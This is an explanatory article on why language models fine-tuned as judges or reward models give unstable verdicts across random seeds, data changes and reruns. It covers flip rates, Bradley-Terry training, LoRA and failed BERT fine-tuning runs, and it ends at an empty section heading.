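# Instability of language models fine-tuned as judges

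## What is a fine-tuned judge, and what does it mean for its verdicts to be unstable?

In AI research, a judge is a language model that scores another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use judges because human readers are slow and expensive. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) lists their usual jobs: evaluating answers, comparing systems, ranking models, and producing preference data for training further models. Some judges are general-purpose models working from a written instruction, while others have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of human judgement. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights a model acquired in pre-training, its first long pass over a huge body of text, using a much smaller and more specific dataset.

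Running the same fine-tuning recipe twice can produce two judges that disagree. When people have labeled only a few examples, the verdicts may depend on which ones they happened to label and on random numbers drawn during training. Training can also damage abilities the model already had.

### How a judge is made

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, represents a judgement as R = J(C1, …, Cn), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. With one candidate, the result is usually a score, such as 4 out of 5. With two, it is a choice between them, sometimes with a tie allowed.

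A judge can give its verdict as text. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe one such judge, Themis, which they built, in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*. Their grading prompt states the type of task, lists criteria in order of importance, and describes five grades. The judge replies with an overall grade and reasons. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 such gradings and 5,000 pairwise comparisons, and Hu and colleagues fine-tuned open Qwen-2 models to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues say is the most widely used method for training judges. The procedure is the same with human labels, except that the target text is a person's verdict, often without written reasons.

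Judges can also be trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and training makes the whole text more likely if the verdict matches the label. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points to a weakness of this method on subjective tasks, where the verdict depends heavily on which criteria the judge applies. The reward based on the label applies equally to every word of the reasoning and gives no explicit guidance on which criteria to use.

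A reward model gives each answer a single number rather than writing text, and developers mostly use that number as the training signal for other models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes making a reward model by attaching a small linear layer to a pre-trained language model. The layer turns the model's final internal state into a scalar score. This new layer normally starts from random values, which is one source of randomness in training.

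People rarely supply scalar scores that a model could copy, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of an answer winning is its share of the combined strength. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, and the strength is e raised to that score, then dividing through gives

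P(y2 preferred to y1) = σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training looks for weights that make the observed human choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with y_w the answer the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected, that means minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so a pair in the wrong order changes the weights much more than one already in the right order. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. Two training runs can therefore produce judges that give different raw scores but make the same choices, and a test of stability has to compare the choices.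 According to the textbook, the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

### Why labels are few, and what training changes

Hu and colleagues call manual evaluation expensive and prone to subjective inconsistency. Expert judgements cost even more. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that MT-Bench, the most widely used benchmark for checking judges, has only 2,391 comparisons with expert human judgements. New criteria also need new labels. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) wanted open models to rate chatbot replies for bias, toxicity and personalisation as one particular set of annotators did, and even a large stock of general helpfulness labels is not much use for that.

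The number of human-labelled items available for fitting a judge, called the label budget, is therefore often small. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) compares several methods of fitting judges to human ratings, and their budgets include 30, 100, 1,000 and at most 1,500 items. These budgets are far smaller than the number of weights in a language model, which runs into the billions.

Full fine-tuning can change all of those weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps them fixed and adds a trainable correction to some of the network's weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so a matrix W becomes W + BA. A W with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. *Human-Residual Steering* uses this rank to reproduce an earlier LoRA-trained judge, with corrections on four attention matrices in every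 block of the network. The earlier work did not report the shape of its LoRA matrices, so it had to be chosen for the reproduction.

LoRA can change a judge's behaviour a great deal even though it leaves the original weights fixed, because every answer passes through W + BA while the correction is in place. Deleting the correction restores the original model. A frozen judge stays closer to the starting point. Its original weights do not change, and the labels are used to fit only its prompt, its output or a small added part. Janusko and colleagues did this by training a short string of artificial prompt vectors, which the model receives alongside the ordinary text.

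### Four problems under one name

Suppose a team trains a judge on 500 human-labelled comparisons, using a fixed training recipe. It then submits the same test item to the judge twice and gets different verdicts. This is rerun noise. It is unrelated to fine-tuning and also occurs in judges that nobody has retrained.

Now the team trains a second judge on the same 500 comparisons and changes only the seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial values of new layers and the order of the examples. If the two judges disagree by more than rerun noise can explain, some of the variance comes from the training process.

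The team could also keep the seed and change the data slightly, perhaps by replacing 25 of the 500 comparisons. If verdicts then change on test items with no obvious connection to those 25, the judge is sensitive to its training data. In practice, this sensitivity is hard to separate cleanly from seed effects, because adding or removing examples also changes which examples share a training step.

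To detect damage to the pre-training prior, we have to compare the judge with the model it started as. The prior consists of the internal features, leanings and instruction-following ability that the model brings to judging before fine-tuning. A single training run can damage it. Several runs may all lose the same ability, so judges can agree perfectly with one another even though they are all damaged.

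Seed variance, data sensitivity and damage to the prior come from fine-tuning, but much of the literature on unreliable judges is about other problems. For instance, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tests commercial models without further fine-tuning. It separates random variation within a judge from bias towards the first answer, sensitivity to prompt wording, and disagreement between judge models.

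### What accuracy hides

The flip rate is the share of test items on which two judges, or two runs of one judge, give different verdicts. Measuring it takes no human labels, and it can't be calculated from accuracy.

Take two judges that each get 80% of items right on a two-way choice. If both are wrong about an item they must have made the same wrong choice, since there is only one available. So they disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. Let b be the share of items that both get wrong. Each judge is then alone in its error on 0.20 − b of the items, and

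flip rate = 2 × (0.20 − b) = 0.40 − 2b.

If the two judges make all their errors on the same items, b is 0.20 and they never disagree. If they share no errors, b is 0 and they disagree on 40% of items. If their errors are independent, b is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 and they disagree on 32%. A results table would show 80% accuracy for both judges in all three cases. Real pairs of trained judges probably disagree less often than independent ones would, because some items are hard for every judge, but how much less has to be measured.

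*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of one pre-trained model fine-tuned with two random seeds, 42 and 52. Both versions reach 60% accuracy, but they agree on only 20% of their predictions. On a two-way choice, this is the lowest agreement possible for two models with 60% accuracy.

For more than two runs, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that differ on each item, averaged over items. Yagubyan uses the same term for the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict, which gives smaller numbers. If ten runs split seven to three on an item, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so Ayyagari's rate is 47%, while Yagubyan's is 30%.

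A low flip rate is not evidence that a judge is right. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself most of the 16 judges they reran (0.992, where 1 is perfect). Yet its verdicts were consistently biased by the order of the answers, with the share of wins for the answer shown first 19 percentage points away from an even split.

### How much an unchanged judge varies

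Any disagreement between two trained judges has to be compared with how much each judge's own verdicts vary between reruns. Part of that variation comes from sampling. A text-generating judge normally picks each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, and its score depends on the reasoning it happens to write, as *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) stresses. In a study of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variance between reruns to temperature, depending on the judge.

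Hosted commercial models can give different verdicts on the same comparison even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word. In a pilot at that setting, Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same two answers ten times for each of 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The average flip rate was 6.4%. Ayyagari suspects several causes, including rounding differences that arise when servers process requests in batches, but did not test them. In the full study, with ten candidate models and all 500 prompts, the same judge's rate was 4.9%. Across four judges and two pairwise benchmarks, rates ranged from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). These rates are lower bounds because the cloud service may sometimes have returned a stored answer.

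Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reports a much larger figure. GPT-4.1 judged two models' fixed answers to the 500 prompts in a later version of Arena-Hard, again at temperature zero, and an identical rerun changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts.

| Study | Judge, at temperature zero | What counts as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari, pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One verdict (A, B or tie) differs between two runs | 6.4% |
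| Ayyagari, full study | Four judges | The same | 0.13% to 9.7% |
| Yorke, default setup | GPT-4.1, reasoning before the verdict | A win, tie or loss built from two verdicts differs between two runs | 21.2% |
| Yorke, label-only setups | GPT-4.1, verdict alone | The same | 2.0% to 7.0% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini; GPT-4.1-mini | One verdict departs from the majority, with answer order shuffled | 2.8%; 7.9% |

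The 6.4% and the 21.2% measure different things. Ayyagari counts single verdicts, each from one call to the judge, while Yorke counts outcomes for a prompt, each of which combines two calls. In Yorke, the judge compares the answers in one order and then in the other, each time choosing from five levels that range from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averages the two results and takes the sign, so a change in either call can change the outcome.

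Making two calls instead of one probably does not explain the whole gap. If each call changed independently on 6.4% of items, at least one of the two would change on about 12%. Yorke suggests further reasons. The two models were chosen because their published comparison was close to even, so many items are near-ties. A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other also counts as a win, but counting these cases as ties only lowers the rate to 19.3%. The output format may matter most, because GPT-4.1's rates were within Ayyagari's range when it returned a verdict without reasoning. Those setups also dropped some other instructions, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

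In both studies, verdicts changed mostly on close comparisons. Only 12.5% of the comparisons in Ayyagari's main Arena-Hard run ever changed verdict, but within that group about 40% of run pairs disagreed. Both studies also show that an average score, like accuracy, can hide changes in individual verdicts. Between Yorke's first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other, but reruns moved the overall score by only about one point in 100.

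Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, but newer ones may have the same problem. Norman and colleagues included models released as late as spring 2026 in their temperature-zero reruns. Average self-agreement was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.98 on both.

One way to use such a floor is to subtract it, as *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) does to test whether rewording an instruction changes verdicts. It runs each wording twice and subtracts the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings. The same design would work with two seeds in place of two wordings. The paper warns that subtraction can make a very noisy judge look robust, because its agreement is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much further. It therefore does not interpret any case where self-agreement is below 0.90.

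The floor may be much lower than the table suggests for a judge that a team has trained and runs itself. Yorke cites a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation in open-weight judges run locally at temperature zero. Ayyagari and Yorke have since measured variation in hosted models. A reward model has no sampling step. If its verdicts are identical on a rerun, any disagreement with a reward model trained from another seed comes from the training.

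## How much do judges trained on the same data disagree?

Reward models give the cleanest measurements because rerun noise is not a problem for them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work with an experiment on T5, a family of Google language models then a few years old.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights), the researchers pre-trained T5 from scratch five times. The five versions differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and which part of the pre-training text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size, all trained on the same labels.

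Two of the three tasks used human preferences between pairs of texts, which were summaries of Reddit posts in TL;DR and chatbot replies in Helpfulness. The Helpfulness models trained on about 22,000 comparisons, far more than the 30 to 1,500 items used in *Human-Residual Steering*. The third task, checking whether a summary is consistent with its source, used labels on single texts.

The 25 models did about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The middle size, T5-large, averaged 69.3% on TL;DR with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The largest standard deviation across all tasks and sizes was 1.2 points.

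Eisenstein and colleagues then sampled new answers from a separate language model and checked how often two reward models picked the same answer as the best. The disagreement rates below are 100% minus their agreement figures. When there are only two answers, the disagreement rate is the flip rate.

| Task and model size | 2 answers, same pre-training | 2 answers, different pre-training | 16 answers, same pre-training | 16 answers, different pre-training |
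|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 9.6% | 18.9% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 11.4% | 22.0% | 34.9% | 60.6% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 14.1% | 21.9% | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 11.5% | 19.5% | 38.0% | 59.4% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 12.6% | 19.0% | 42.1% | 58.7% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 14.0% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 56.4% |

Two models from different pre-training runs picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. The same models disagreed on one pair in five when comparing two answers. Disagreement is higher with 16 answers because several often score near the top, and a small change in the scores is enough to put another one first. Models picking at random would differ 94% of the time.

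The columns for the same pre-training apply to a team that downloads one base model and trains its judge twice, since only the fine-tuning seed varies there. That seed alone changed the verdict on 10% to 14% of pairs. Changing the pre-training seed as well raised the rate to between 19% and 22%. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about half to three-quarters of the pairwise disagreement, although flip rates from two causes don't simply add up. The effect of the fine-tuning seed grew with model size on both tasks. Three sizes of one model family are limited evidence for a trend, but they give no reason to expect larger models to be less sensitive to the seed.

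In practice, base models differ in much more than their random seed. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test set for reward models, reports that in some domains, such as maths, the choice of base model has an overwhelming effect on accuracy, while the choice of preference data shows no clear trend.

Picking different answers matters less if the answers are nearly tied. For T5-large on TL;DR, the answer a reward model picked as the best of 16 scored on average 1.67 points higher than a random one according to that model, 1.55 points higher according to other models from the same pre-training, and 1.25 points higher according to models from different pre-trainings. Models that share a pre-training therefore seem to disagree mostly about which of several good-looking answers is best. But their agreement may make them look more reliable than they are. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that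 such models share errors and so overrate the same answers.

### Underspecification

They attribute the disagreement to underspecification, where many different models fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs. Suppose the preferred summary in every training pair is both longer and more accurate than the rejected one. A reward model that scores length and one that scores accuracy will then both fit the labels perfectly. Only a pair with a short accurate summary and a long inaccurate one would distinguish them, and the data contains no such pair. Which of the two models a team gets depends on something other than the labels, such as the seed or the features learned in pre-training.

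The models' similar accuracy on familiar data is weaker evidence for this than it looks. By the formula given earlier, two judges that are each right on 69.3% of pairs may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 61% of them. The small standard deviations in accuracy therefore don't show that the 25 models agreed on familiar inputs and disagreed only on new ones. Some of the disagreement on newly sampled answers could also come from answers being close in quality rather than from unfamiliar text. Better evidence comes from the same authors' reinforcement-learning runs, where the reward models' rankings of a model's outputs diverged further as training changed those outputs.

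*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled its preference data, which includes the Helpfulness comparisons. The flip rate of about 12% between reward models looks modest next to this 37% disagreement between people, though the two figures don't refer to the same pairs.

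### Ten heads on one frozen model

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) compared ten reward-model scoring layers, called heads, on one shared network. They first fine-tuned all of Gemma-2B-IT, a small open Google model, with a single head on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they froze the network, attached nine more heads, and trained all ten on the same data.

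The ten reward models, which the paper calls independently trained, have much more in common than ten fully retrained models would, because every head reads the same features and the heads have only 20,480 weights in total. Their scores still varied a good deal on test items from RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, in which every prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Across the ten heads, the variance of the score for a preferred answer ranged from roughly 3 to 14, which is a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 to 3.7 points on what the paper describes as a 20-point scale. Some of this variation may be left over from the heads' random starting values, because this training stage lasted only 2,060 steps at a low learning rate.

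There is an obvious objection to using these variances as a measure of disagreement. As noted earlier, Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, and the free constant can vary from one prompt to the next. If r(x, y) fits the labels, then so does

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),

where C(x) can be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls the scores for each pair towards a total of zero. Banerjee and colleagues describe no such penalty.

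C(x) cancels out of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, so the variance of that difference is the relevant measure of disagreement. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, report this variance for ten heads built in the same way. The last two columns of the table, which are not from their paper, are estimates of the flip rate between two heads, assuming an average score difference of 1 or 3 points.

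| RewardBench subset | Score of preferred answer, mean variance | Score difference, mean variance | Score difference, median variance | Estimated flip rate, 1-point margin | Estimated flip rate, 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 32% | 1% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 24% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

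The objection is mostly right. If the heads' errors on the two answers were unrelated and equally large, the variance of the difference between the scores would be twice the variance of a single score, or about 8.4 on Chat and 9.4 on Reasoning. The actual variance is 28% of that on Chat and 1% on Reasoning. Most of the variance in raw scores therefore comes from a shift that affects both answers alike and can't change a verdict. But the differences still vary, particularly on Chat, so the heads differ by more than a shift.

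### What margin should the variance be compared with?

Whether the remaining variance changes any verdicts depends on the margin, meaning how far apart the two scores are on average. Let m be the average margin for a pair across many retrained reward models, and s its standard deviation. If the margins roughly follow a normal distribution, the share of models that prefer the less popular answer is

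p = Φ(−|m| / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two models picked at random then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is how the table's estimates were made, using the median variance for s².

The variances for the ten heads come without margins, but we can calculate a typical margin from the T5 experiment. The better of two scores exceeds their average by half the gap between them, so the average gap is twice the gain from choosing the better of two answers. For T5-large on TL;DR, the average score was 0.785 for a single answer and 1.368 for the better of two, which makes the average gap 1.17. Across both preference tasks and all three sizes, the average gap is between about 0.8 and 1.3.

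Gemma's training provides a rough check on this. The group stopped the first stage once the loss reached 0.3. Because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, an average loss of 0.3 requires an average margin of at least 1.05 in favour of the preferred answer. A margin of about 1 therefore seems a sensible first comparison. At that margin, the median standard deviation on Chat, 1.2, would change many verdicts. Margins on RewardBench could well be larger, since its pairs have a known better answer, and at a margin of 3 points the same standard deviation would change hardly any verdicts.

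The low variance on Reasoning needs the same caution. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads' preferences are much more consistent there. That may be true, but the variance could also be low because the paired answers have similar internal states in the network. Each head is a linear function of the internal state, so the score difference for a pair is the head's weights multiplied by the difference between the two states. If the states are similar, as they might be for two programs that differ by one bug, both the variance and the margin will be small. A variance of 0.01 is small relative to a margin of 1, but with a margin of 0.05 the heads could still disagree about which answer is better.

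The spread of judges' margins can be misleading by itself, as results from Wang and colleagues show. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic preference data, each with the examples in a different order, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the margin for every training pair. In one pair, a refusal to give a singer's home address beat an answer that supplied an address by 9.16 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.99. In another, two short replies to someone planning a running routine both asked what kind they had in mind. The mean margin for that pair was 0.0027 and the standard deviation was 0.22, so the models disagreed about which reply was better even though the spread was smaller.

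The first pair has more than four times the spread of the second, but its margin is over nine standard deviations from zero, so another training run would almost certainly give the same verdict. For the second pair, either verdict is nearly equally likely. When the researchers sorted all the training pairs by average margin, the standard deviation was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. Scores therefore varied most between runs on pairs with large margins, where a change of verdict is less likely. The models had trained on these pairs, though, and margins on new pairs may be smaller.

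Many of the verdicts that a new seed would change are probably on pairs whose two answers are about equally good. On validation pairs with margins near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 54.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the 500 pairs with the largest margins. But models trained with different seeds can also agree with each other and contradict the human label. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average preferred the answer that the human had rejected. For one such pair, the margin was −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so all ten models very likely preferred the rejected answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the labels on such pairs are wrong.

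### Fine-tuning the base as well

Full fine-tuning changes the features as well as the head, so the experiment with a frozen Gemma network may miss some of the variation. Banerjee and colleagues also built twenty heads on Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, this time with preference training that updated all sixteen layers of the network. They used about 9,200 human comparisons, fewer than in the Gemma experiment.

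The twenty heads were weak judges, averaging 58.6% accuracy on 485 held-out pairs. Their average loss was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both answers the same score. Two judges with that accuracy could disagree on up to 83% of pairs, but the paper doesn't report score variances for these heads. Those variances would be hard to interpret as seed variance because the heads trained together on one shared network, in a single training run of the base model. The T5 experiment is a better guide to what happens when someone repeats the whole fine-tuning process.

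### Agreement item by item on classification tasks

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* retrains the whole model for each random seed. It fine-tunes RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language-understanding tests. It reports accuracy and how often each pair of runs gave the same prediction on the same item. The tasks involve classification, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rather than judging. They usually leave less room for taste than comparing two chatbot replies.

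| Task | Training examples | Mean accuracy and standard deviation | Items on which two seeds differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 363,846 | 92.0% ± 0.1 | 4.0% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 9,427 | 85.1% ± 0.2 | 5.2% |
| RTE, GLUE version (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,490 | 84.0% ± 0.5 | 7.2% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 5,428 | 68.4% ± 2.8 | 20.9% |
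| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 2,500 | 69.6% ± 18.2 | 28.2% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 400 | 73.2% ± 12.8 | 32.4% |

On BoolQ, accuracy barely changed between seeds, but two runs gave different answers on about 5% of items. If the runs had made their errors independently, they would be expected to disagree on 25% of items, so most errors were common to both.

The bottom two rows show another kind of instability: accuracy itself varies by more than ten points. Some runs appear not to have learned the task at all. Small datasets may be part of the reason, but the two versions of RTE have almost the same number of training examples and very different results. The learning rate for the SuperGLUE version was twice as high. Across all tasks, the correlation between training size and agreement was only 0.41, so more labels generally helped but did not guarantee stable predictions.

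### Judges that write out their verdicts

Much less is known about judges that generate text. No published study appears to have retrained one on the same human labels with several seeds and reported the flip rate between them. Large training efforts don't necessarily fill this gap. *RewardBench 2* covers many reward models trained with different settings and seeds, but its detailed comparison lists only the best model for each combination of base model and training data, so it doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

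The closest recent evidence comes from another kind of task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports LoRA training runs that differed only in the seed, which set the initial values of one of the two LoRA matrices and the order of the data. The researchers always took the model's most likely next word, which removed sampling noise. On a reasoning benchmark of about 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone would give an uncertainty of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Overall scores varied much more than they did for the T5 reward models, but the tasks are too different to attribute this to generating text.

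Anyone measuring this for a text-generating judge would have to subtract rerun noise, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do for reworded instructions. Suppose that on some item one trained judge picks answer A with probability p₁ and another does so with probability p₂. Single verdicts from the two judges differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). If each judge instead reruns the item against itself, the average flip rate is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

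(p₁ − p₂)²,

which is zero only when the two judges have the same tendency on that item. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the judges would disagree 42% of the time, but 33 of those 42 points would be rerun noise. In the pilot by Ayyagari, a judge that nobody had retrained already changed 6.4% of its verdicts, so a flip rate of 10% between two fine-tuned judges could be mostly noise of this kind. For the T5 reward models, a similar figure was entirely due to training.

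## Why does training on few labels give a different judge each time?

Sometimes a training run fails to fit its labels and produces a poor judge, even though another seed would have produced a good one. But judges can also disagree when every run has fitted the labels perfectly, because the labels don't determine every verdict. Training loss can usually distinguish these cases, since it stays high when a run has failed and falls close to zero when the model has fitted its labels. Better training settings can prevent failed runs, but they can't add information missing from the labels.

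### Failed runs in BERT

Much of the research on failed runs used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its developers found that the large version gave erratic results on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times and kept the run that did best on held-out data. According to *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023), the best of many BERT runs could beat some of BERT's more recent variants.

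Most papers attributed the instability to the small number of training examples. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, tested that explanation by fine-tuning BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three GLUE datasets, using 25 random seeds per dataset. They counted a run as failed if the resulting model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

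With the usual three passes over 1,000 examples, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. In batches of 16, those three passes take only about 190 training steps. The full datasets take about 690 steps for MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), 1,600 for CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and 19,600 for QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). When the researchers kept the 1,000 examples but trained for the full number of steps, only one of the 75 runs failed, and the spread in scores was almost as small as with the full datasets. The extra failures therefore came from stopping too early, though having fewer labels still lowered average scores.

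In ten failed runs on RTE, another GLUE task with two possible answers, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving each answer a 50% chance. The models had not learned even their training data, so overfitting does not explain the failures either. The gradients, which determine how much each weight changes, had shrunk almost to nothing in the lower layers, so little besides the top layers kept changing. By the end of training, the lower layers' gradients were nearly 100 times smaller than in a successful run.

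### Steps that were too large and too few

Part of the trouble was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It changes each weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training, and Adam normally corrects for this. BERT's developers left out the correction, and many software libraries copied their version. With Adam's usual settings, the uncorrected change at step t is too large by a factor of

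(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t).

The first step is 3.2 times too large. The factor peaks at 6.6 around step 12, is still 3.3 at step 96, and falls to 1.3 by step 1,000. Every step in a short run is therefore several times too large, while most steps in a long run are nearly the right size.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect with 50 seeds in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*. Without the correction, 48% of runs on RTE scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread on all four small datasets they tested.

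They also suspected that BERT's top layers were too specialised for the pre-training task of filling in missing words. To test this, they reset the top one to six of its 24 layers to random values before fine-tuning. The table gives average test scores and standard deviations over 20 seeds, with 1,000 training examples and the corrected optimiser. Three passes over the training data took 96 steps, and the longer runs took between 200 and 3,200, depending on the task.

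| Task | Three passes | Three passes, top layers reset | Longer training | Longer training, top layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 77.2 ± 0.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 77.6 ± 0.6 |
| QNLI | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 82.1 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 83.8 ± 2.1 | 86.0 ± 1.2 |
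| SST (is a film review positive?) | 89.7 ± 1.5 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |

Resetting layers makes the starting point more random, yet the results varied less, which is good evidence that the pre-trained top layers were a bad place to start. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, found a related weakness. When they added a little noise to one layer's output, its effect faded quickly in the lower layers but became erratic in the higher ones. The remedies in the table overlap, though. Longer training alone gives most of the benefit of resetting, so we can't assign each cause a distinct share of the total instability.

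### The variation that remained

Mosbach and colleagues combined the corrected optimiser with 20 passes over the data. Across 25 seeds, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8 points on CoLA and from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC, but only from 4.5 to 2.7 on RTE. They attribute the remaining variation to generalisation, since models with nearly the same training loss still scored differently on new items.

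Some of that remainder may be chance on a small test set. If verdicts change independently from item to item with flip rate f, accuracy on n items has a standard deviation across seeds of

√(f / 2n),

even when no seed is better than any other. RTE's development set had 278 items, so a flip rate of 20% would by itself produce a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Mosbach and colleagues also discuss a measure of stability for individual items, which is exactly half the flip rate when there are two possible verdicts, but they track only the overall score in their experiments. The BERT studies therefore provide much better evidence about how to prevent failed runs than about how to make individual verdicts repeatable.

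### Larger models and LoRA

The missing correction should rarely matter today, because PyTorch's standard version of Adam includes it. Too few steps could still be a problem. Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data, which takes only 16 steps with 500 comparisons in batches of 32. The argument about top layers probably applies less well to judges that write their verdicts, since they still use the output layer to predict words. A reward model is closer to BERT's situation because its output layer is new.

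LoRA is also sensitive to training settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds. In one comparison at learning rates fixed in advance, 12 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. At the rates selected later, every LoRA run was within one point of full fine-tuning's median, so the earlier gap was mostly due to a poor learning rate.

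With suitable settings, accuracy can be very stable. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points across three seeds for two LoRA methods on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. On a smaller model, it reports almost the same spread for three runs with the same seed (0.24 points) as for six runs with different seeds (0.25 points). The training software did not force the GPU to do its arithmetic in a repeatable way, so rounding differences could build up during training. A team may therefore be unable to reproduce its judge even if it records the seed.

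Bad runs still happen. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs that differed only in the seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Unlike the failed BERT runs, it had learned something. A shortage of data probably does not explain its low score, because it trained on 59,107 examples. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

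Noisy labels may make bad runs more likely. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, on a classification task with 40% of the labels deliberately made wrong. Depending on the seed, training produced either a robust model or a collapsed one. Human preference labels also contain plenty of disagreement, but it is probably less random than these errors.

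### When the labels leave a verdict open

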